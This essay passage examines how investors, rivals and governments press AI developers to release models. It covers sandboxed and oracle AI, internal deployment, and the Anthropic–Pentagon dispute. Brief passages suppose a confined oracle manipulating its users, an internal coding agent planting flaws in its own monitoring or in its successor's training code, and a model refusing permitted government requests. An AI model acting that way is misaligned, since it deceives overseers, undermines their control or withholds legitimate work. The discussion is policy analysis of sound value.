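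On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow the general pace of development unless the whole industry does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a particular model that failed its tests but keep competing with its rivals. They would conflict if every model strong enough to keep up was also too dangerous to release.

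OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, so the public can't yet read its account of the same risks. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he expected the company to go public in 2027, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. Until then, OpenAI has reason to show strong growth, so a long gap between models would come at an awkward time.

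### Cases where a company changed its mind

The best-documented reversal happened at Google, which needed no outside investors. By 2021 it had LaMDA, a chatbot capable of fluent, open-ended conversation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused to let outside researchers use LaMDA or to add it to Google's voice assistant, because it did not meet Google's safety and fairness standards. Two of LaMDA's leading engineers left in frustration and founded their own chatbot company. Google later let some of the public try LaMDA in a limited test app.

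OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, Google staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size ran a greater "reputational risk" than a startup and had to move more conservatively, according to CNBC. In January the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found it was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

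This is strong evidence that a rival's success can change a company's standard for release, since the change is explicit in the presentation and no new safety result explains it. It is weaker evidence about investors, because Google's founders control most of the votes and its advertising business paid for the work. Shareholders reacted mainly after the announcement, when a factual error in a Bard advertisement helped cut the value of Google's parent company by about $100 billion in a day. They sold because of a bad demonstration, and may also have feared that Google was losing.

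The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI launched one day before it.

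In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had early access to OpenAI's o3 model, separately said it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time. Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but automated tests find mainly what their designers thought to look for, and the dangers the GPT-4 tester described took time to notice.

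The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the haste. No published account of either episode shows an investor asking for a launch date, so the claim that funders shortened these tests is, for now, inferred from incentives. OpenAI released o3 about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank round, when most of SoftBank's money had yet to arrive, so it may have wanted to please investors. But SoftBank had tied the money to the restructuring, and OpenAI had reason to hurry anyway because of a rival.

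### Who pays for an accident

Investors also have reasons to want caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned them a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. Large customers may also be slower to buy from a developer they can't rely on. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, and Brockman says winning them means building confidence in the technology and being a dependable partner. These customers may prefer a predictable system to one released two months earlier, although they worry mainly about errors in their own work rather than harm to other people.

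Holding back a model does not necessarily frighten investors. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release in April 2026, when the company was worth around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to list, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. At its offer price in November, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and restricted shares. Revenue growth explains much of that rise, and some investors may have taken the decision as proof of how capable the model was, but withholding the model did not stop the company's value from rising.

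Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. A venture fund with stakes in many startups expects most of them to fail and makes its money on the few that succeed, so it can accept a gamble that could ruin any one of them. A disaster would hurt the fund less than the developer, and far less than the public. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists this mismatch between concentrated rewards and widely spread risks among the main reasons to regulate.

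An index fund, by contrast, owns a slice of nearly every large company. If an AI accident shut down banks or power grids, the fund would lose money on those holdings even if the developer paid no damages. It also owns the developer's listed rivals, so it has little reason to care which of them wins. In the earlier invented example, the developer would wait only if an accident cost it at least 607 with a rival, or 216 without one. Rivalry doesn't affect a fund with equal stakes in both companies, so its threshold is 216. If just over 4% of the accident's 5,000 cost to society fell on listed companies, and the fund held all of them in the same proportion, it would be better off if the developer waited.

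Real portfolios are less evenly balanced. Chip makers and cloud companies make up a large part of the stock market, and they profit when AI use grows. Some are also among the developers' largest investors. Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models, so they gain from a wide release in all three ways. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and other industry suppliers joined a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing. A disaster that hit the whole economy would hurt these companies, but in ordinary times they benefit when people use AI more and sooner.

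Spreading investments doesn't help with the worst outcomes either. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so that risk gives investors no financial reason to prefer one to the other. For catastrophes short of extinction, Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the losses, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Uninsured losses would fall largely on the victims and on governments. Index funds may soon own many Anthropic shares, since the company could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 days of trading. These funds have more financial reason than most investors to want Anthropic to be patient, but its founders can outvote them.

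## Whether a sandboxed AI can earn its keep without release

Investors would have much less reason to press for release if a developer could pay them while keeping its system sandboxed. Carl Feynman's imaginary visitors all profited from a machine that never left its box, and a real developer might do the same by selling what its confined system produces.

An agent trained in one of Cannell's simboxes would have little commercial value, because it would know too little about the real world to design a drug or write useful software. Its makers could supply the missing knowledge, but Cannell relied on the agent's ignorance to prevent escape. Mathematics largely avoids this trade-off, because a proof needs hardly any facts about the outside world and a computer can check it, so nobody has to trust its author.

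### Proofs from an unreleased model

OpenAI has tried something similar, although its model ran inside the company rather than in a sealed simulation. On 8 September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents found the solution using a model that the public cannot use. According to The Next Web, they took about 88 hours, and OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

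Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with claimed results on 372 groups of related problems. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Much of this work is probably sound. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing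 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it also revised 14 others.

OpenAI earns nothing directly from these proofs. It gave the manuscripts away under an open-source licence, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company will not claim the prize. Even if somebody paid $1 million for each of the 372 groups, the total would equal about ten days of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. That comparison may understate what a sandboxed AI could earn, because nobody can patent a theorem, while the design of a better battery might sell for far more. It also leaves out publicity, which may help a company that solves famous problems raise money or win customers, though nobody has estimated by how much.

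People also take far longer to check the proofs than the model takes to produce them. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October OpenAI announced a result on another Clay Institute prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory in particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists checks it.

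The manuscripts have also given outsiders a new reason to want the model released. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. OpenAI says it is working on a release but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

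### Selling answers and keeping the oracle

An AI system that knows about the real world is worth more commercially, even if it only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called such a system an oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They thought an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but they shared Chalmers's worry that it could manipulate the people who consult it.

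Google has profited from narrower systems in roughly this way. In 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves algorithms. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to invest about $75 billion that year, mostly in servers and data centres, so the saving might be worth around $500 million a year. AlphaEvolve tested candidate programs on a simulation of the data centres, and engineers could read the resulting program before they ran it.

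Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, uses AI to design drugs for pharmaceutical firms. In January 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the work reached milestones. Most of that money depends on laboratory work and clinical trials that take years. At the 15% discount rate in the earlier invented example, a payment ten years away is worth about a quarter of the same payment today. But giving the AI wider access would barely shorten a clinical trial, so even very impatient funders of a drug-designing oracle might gain little by opening the sandbox.

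### Why a system that acts can beat one that advises

The pressure is greater where human checking is the main delay, because more speed is lost to checking as models get faster. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, an AI does it in six minutes, and an expert needs two hours to check the result. The job then takes 2.1 hours, nearly five times faster than the person, but it would be 100 times faster without the check. If the next model needs only 36 seconds, the checked job still takes about two hours, while the unchecked job is 1,000 times faster than the person.

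A firm will keep checking if mistakes cost it enough. If the expert charges $100 an hour and the AI makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, the check pays for itself when a mistake would cost the firm more than $20,000, assuming the expert would catch it. If the AI improves to one mistake in 1,000, the threshold rises to $200,000. A maker of aircraft parts might still check, but many other firms would stop. As with early release, a firm may stop too soon when mistakes mainly hurt other people.

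Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, predicted that oracles would not remain pure oracles for long. Their main example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A trader who stops to approve each order loses to one who doesn't. They expected financial firms to adopt most advances towards general AI just as eagerly. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. Regulators responded by requiring automatic pauses in trading, but still let programs make the trading decisions.

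Trading is an extreme case, because few other businesses lose a sale by taking a minute to think. Sotala and Yampolskiy's other example was the military's move towards weapons that people supervise without approving each attack. That move has been slower than the demand for it. They note that in 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The forces missed both targets, and most unmanned aircraft still have a pilot on the ground.

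A related dispute concerns how to design the AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to a person. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents, meaning systems that act on their own to reach a goal, would win commercially. He argued that they save people the time of carrying out advice. They also find better answers, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run learns more than one that relies on people to make those choices.

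OpenAI's proofs support Gwern's point that agents give better answers, since the company used agents even for pure mathematics. But those agents only needed the freedom to search for a proof. A developer can let a system act freely inside a sandbox and release only its answers, so the need for better answers is little reason to open the sandbox. The time agents save is a much stronger reason to open it.

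Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that highly useful AI does not have to be an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data, and the other estimates how probable an answer is, given those theories. A forecast can change events, as when a predicted election result influences voters, so users could ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system has no effect on anything. Scientists could use the probabilities to choose their next experiment without putting an agent in charge of the laboratory.

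Scientist AI might also remove the checking bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Such a guardrail could work far faster than a human expert. But if it worked, it would mostly make agents safer to release rather than make oracles profitable.

Scientist AI is still a research plan. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue it with about $30 million from donors. Donors who expect no profit can wait for results, but $30 million is a tiny fraction of what frontier developers spend. Even a finished Scientist AI would need safeguards to stop customers from turning it into an agent. A customer could do this by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably make money and connecting the answers to a program that carries them out.

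### Putting the model to work inside the company

A developer can also let a model act, but only on the company's own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its models produced the ratings behind the 26%. METR, which Anthropic has given access to assess its models, found in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

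These numbers are hard to compare with Anthropic's revenue from the models it sells. Claude's share of the code measures volume, and a few lines written by a person may matter more than thousands written by Claude. Doubling the speed of research also does not double revenue, because research makes money mainly when it leads to a model that customers can use. Internal deployment can therefore make a delay more bearable for funders, but most of them will eventually want the company to sell something.

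A developer could sell its weaker models and keep the strongest for itself. In November 2026, Axios reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions another option from the Axios report, offering limited access for business, science and mathematics. Neither company had announced an internal-only policy, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and OpenAI had released two new models for professional use a week earlier. Selling only the weaker models can last only while they keep up with what rivals sell.

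Keeping a model internal would also leave much of the danger in place. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that doing so does not make a model safe. A coding agent inside a developer works on the company's own systems, possibly including the software that monitors it and the code that trains its successor. If it planted a flaw there, later models could inherit the flaw before anyone outside the company had examined the first one. Fewer people would also be in a position to notice strange behaviour, since an unreleased model has a few thousand users at most, compared with millions for a public one, and those few may rely on it to meet their own deadlines.

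*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), found that rules for internal deployment were largely missing. It proposed that developers limit who may use an unreleased model and for what, and share more information with governments. Later that year, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the public cannot read these summaries. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that American safeguards should also cover risky internal uses.

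In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. He recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that safety research is exempt from the 14 days and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

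Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes letting a model help build its successor only after the public has used it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes allowing only publicly released models in a developer's internal research. Both rules would expose models to far more scrutiny before they shaped the next generation. But developers could then use their newest model to speed up their research only after releasing it, which would give them another reason to release it early.

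## How governments and militaries press for access

A developer that dislikes an investor's terms can look for another investor, but it has much less choice about its government, which may be both its customer and its regulator and can lawfully compel it to act. Armed forces are still small customers. In 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic earns that much in little more than a day at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a state can influence a frontier developer, it must do so mostly by means other than buying its products.

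### The powers a state can use

Contracts are the mildest form of pressure. Under ordinary procurement law, an American agency chooses its suppliers and negotiates how it may use what it buys. The Pentagon has used this power with all four companies.

An agency can also stop buying from a supplier, or suspend or debar it under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Suspension or debarment shuts the company out of contracts across the government but gives it a chance to answer the charges. The government did not suspend or debar Anthropic. Instead, President Donald Trump used a social media post to tell every agency to stop using the company's products.

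Two statutes let officials exclude a supplier as a "supply-chain risk". Congress wrote them mainly to guard against sabotaged equipment. Only the defence secretary can use the first, section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might subvert a national security system. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 act on supply-chain security. Heads of other agencies can use it too, and it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic in March 2026.

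The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a stronger tool because it lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used another part of the act to order developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in 2026, but no president is publicly known to have used it to make a developer hand over or alter a model. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a company to make something it does not already sell, such as a model retrained to refuse fewer requests.

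Classification, by contrast, restricts who may see a system. The president can classify information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret. Neither power clearly covers a model that a company trained with its own money. There is no public record of officials using either on a frontier model, though a secrecy order might be kept secret.

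Control of electricity and chips is slower to take effect. State and local authorities approve most American data centres, while the federal government can offer land or faster permits. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips under a 2018 law and has restricted sales to China since October 2022. That has hurt Chinese developers, but the US government has not publicly withheld chips or power from an American developer to gain access to a model. The Chinese government has come closer to using chips as leverage over a domestic developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips had delayed the developer's next model.

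### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He told the Pentagon's leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth estimated neither risk, but argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". A developer choosing between releasing now and waiting a year has to compare the same risks, and the answer can change with the system and the size of the danger, but Hegseth decided in advance for all systems.

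Hegseth ordered officials to be able to deploy the newest models "within 30 days of public release" and to make this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Project leaders must report how fast they deploy. Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

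The 30-day period starts only after a developer releases a model to the public, so this rule does not require anyone to open a sandbox. It mainly limits the time the military has for its own tests, which come after release. A classified annex covers other projects, and their terms could differ.

### Anthropic's two refusals

By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had been arguing over contract terms for months. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous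 warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI to the department's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

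Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening either to treat Claude as too dangerous to use or to treat it as too important to do without.

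Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Michael was the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, and he had also written the risk assessment against Anthropic.

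### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law and established safety protocols. The company said it had the same red lines as Anthropic and would protect them partly by technical means. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI would operate its own safety software, including classifiers to detect forbidden uses. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim to have ruled out mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". The clause does little to prevent any surveillance that is lawful.

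The other two companies have published less. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations.

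Contract files suggest that the Pentagon also wanted changes to a model's behaviour. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted OpenAI contract that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document includes a request for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

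It is unclear whether the document was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but not that OpenAI agreed. The request matters because developers train models to refuse as a safety measure. A developer can change a usage policy without changing the model, but lowering the refusal rate requires a different model or different filters around it.

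### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

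Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not apply, because nobody had shown reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memorandum, written after Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to buy its AI elsewhere.

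The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of section 4713, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the statute suggest that it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

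The courts can both be right about the statutes, which are worded differently. They disagree more directly about the constitutional claims, because Lin saw retaliation for speech and the D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over contract terms. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while the rest of the government may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that no company can promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit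 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The officials' case

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces and Congress writes the laws that limit him, so a supplier that forbids certain uses gains a say that nobody voted to give it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the fate of the troops should not rest with "unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to the government-technology news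 site MeriTalk.

Officials also argued that restrictions could get soldiers killed. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a software company to answer. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, made a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

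The democratic argument is a good reason for a company not to pick and choose among military operations, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government. It is a weaker reason to make a company sell its product for every lawful purpose. Limiting use to lawful purposes also gives less protection than it may seem to, because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Officials could fairly reply that if the law is too loose, Congress should tighten it.

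During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on the warning about a mid-operation shutdown, after Anthropic showed that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Claude itself could still refuse a request. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and should catch most such refusals, but combat may produce situations that the testers did not anticipate. People also die if a model picks the wrong target in such a situation, which is why Anthropic refused the autonomous-weapons work.

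### What the dispute says about sandboxes

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about limits on Claude's use, not about releasing an unproven model from a sandbox. Claude was already on general sale, and the military had its own version. Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) records Anthropic's view that Claude was "not ready for safe use" in either role. To that extent, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to drop a safety condition that Claude had not met, which is a form of erosion. The surveillance ban was different, because much of Anthropic's objection would have stood even if Claude had worked perfectly.

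The case shows that a developer can refuse a state and survive. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, mostly with other customers, since its agreement with the Pentagon was worth far less. Yet the company's value roughly quadrupled between the dispute and its November listing, and the appeals judges had already cited its soaring valuation when they doubted that the designation had done it much harm. A startup that depended on a few defence contractors might have given in.

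Anthropic's refusal did not keep the capability from the government, however, because at least three rivals were willing to supply it. It is therefore hard to predict what a government would do if one developer kept a uniquely powerful system sandboxed. Hegseth was able to exclude Anthropic because he had other vendors. Without them, he would have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act, though no court has tested whether that would work.

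The case of Claude Mythos is more relevant to sandboxing. When Anthropic withheld this model from general release in April 2026, it briefed senior officials first and later gave government partners access, mainly for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it within weeks of the designation. Officials did not have to compel access, because Anthropic included the government among the outside users it selected. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for the public may still trust its own government with it, particularly if the danger is that foreign hackers will soon have something similar.

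### Rival states

American leaders usually justify rushing AI development by pointing to foreign competitors. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. A month later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". When Trump launched his AI Action Plan that July, he described AI as a race and promised that America would win it.

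In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that voluntary pauses cannot change these incentives. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company with military contracts, at the time. Some people propose that states agree to stop if tests find a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking. But armed forces want those capabilities, so a worrying test result may make a general more eager to continue. Without a way to verify a pause, each side would also suspect the other of working in secret. The cadets Chalmers met at West Point had reached a similar conclusion about a ban.

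Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on deterrence instead. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, starting with hacking. They argue that if every state expects this response, none gains by making such a bid. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This kind of deterrence works only if states can tell when a rival is close to a decisive system, which is hard when the work happens inside a sandbox and produces nothing visible. A careful developer's sealed project could look from abroad like a secret weapons programme. The threat also would not prevent ordinary military uses of AI. Under the same strategy, the United States would adopt AI in its armed forces and secure its supply of drones and chips. The claim about voluntary pauses is persuasive for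 capabilities that help win battles, but weaker for a system that a country's own generals could not control, since they would have little use for it.

Procurement records show that the Chinese military also wants AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes were among the largest suppliers, but many contracts went to newer private companies with no declared state ownership. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year had named DeepSeek's models. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would find it harder to refuse as openly as Anthropic did.

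These records cover only what the Chinese military chose to publish, and they show purchases, not pressure on anyone to release a model early. DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models, so an army can use one without asking. Foreign armies can do the same with American models that are released for download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, which Meta had released under a licence that banned military use. Days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta may have already planned the change, but by then its ban had mainly restrained the armed forces that respected the licence.

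### Secrecy and security

Governments also have reasons to restrict access to models, since a state that expects to depend on a model does not want a rival to steal it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two June 2026 directives, an executive order on AI security and a presidential memorandum, as a turn towards a more "custodial" approach, although both still aim to speed up the adoption of advanced AI. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects.

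*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, judged that companies could not yet protect their models from the most capable state hackers and would need the national security community's help to do so. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. But a developer that lets its government guard the weights also gives that government a position inside the company, and the guards have no reason to keep out their own country's military. Likewise, the secrecy that the US government imposed on the Manhattan Project did not stop that government from using the bomb.

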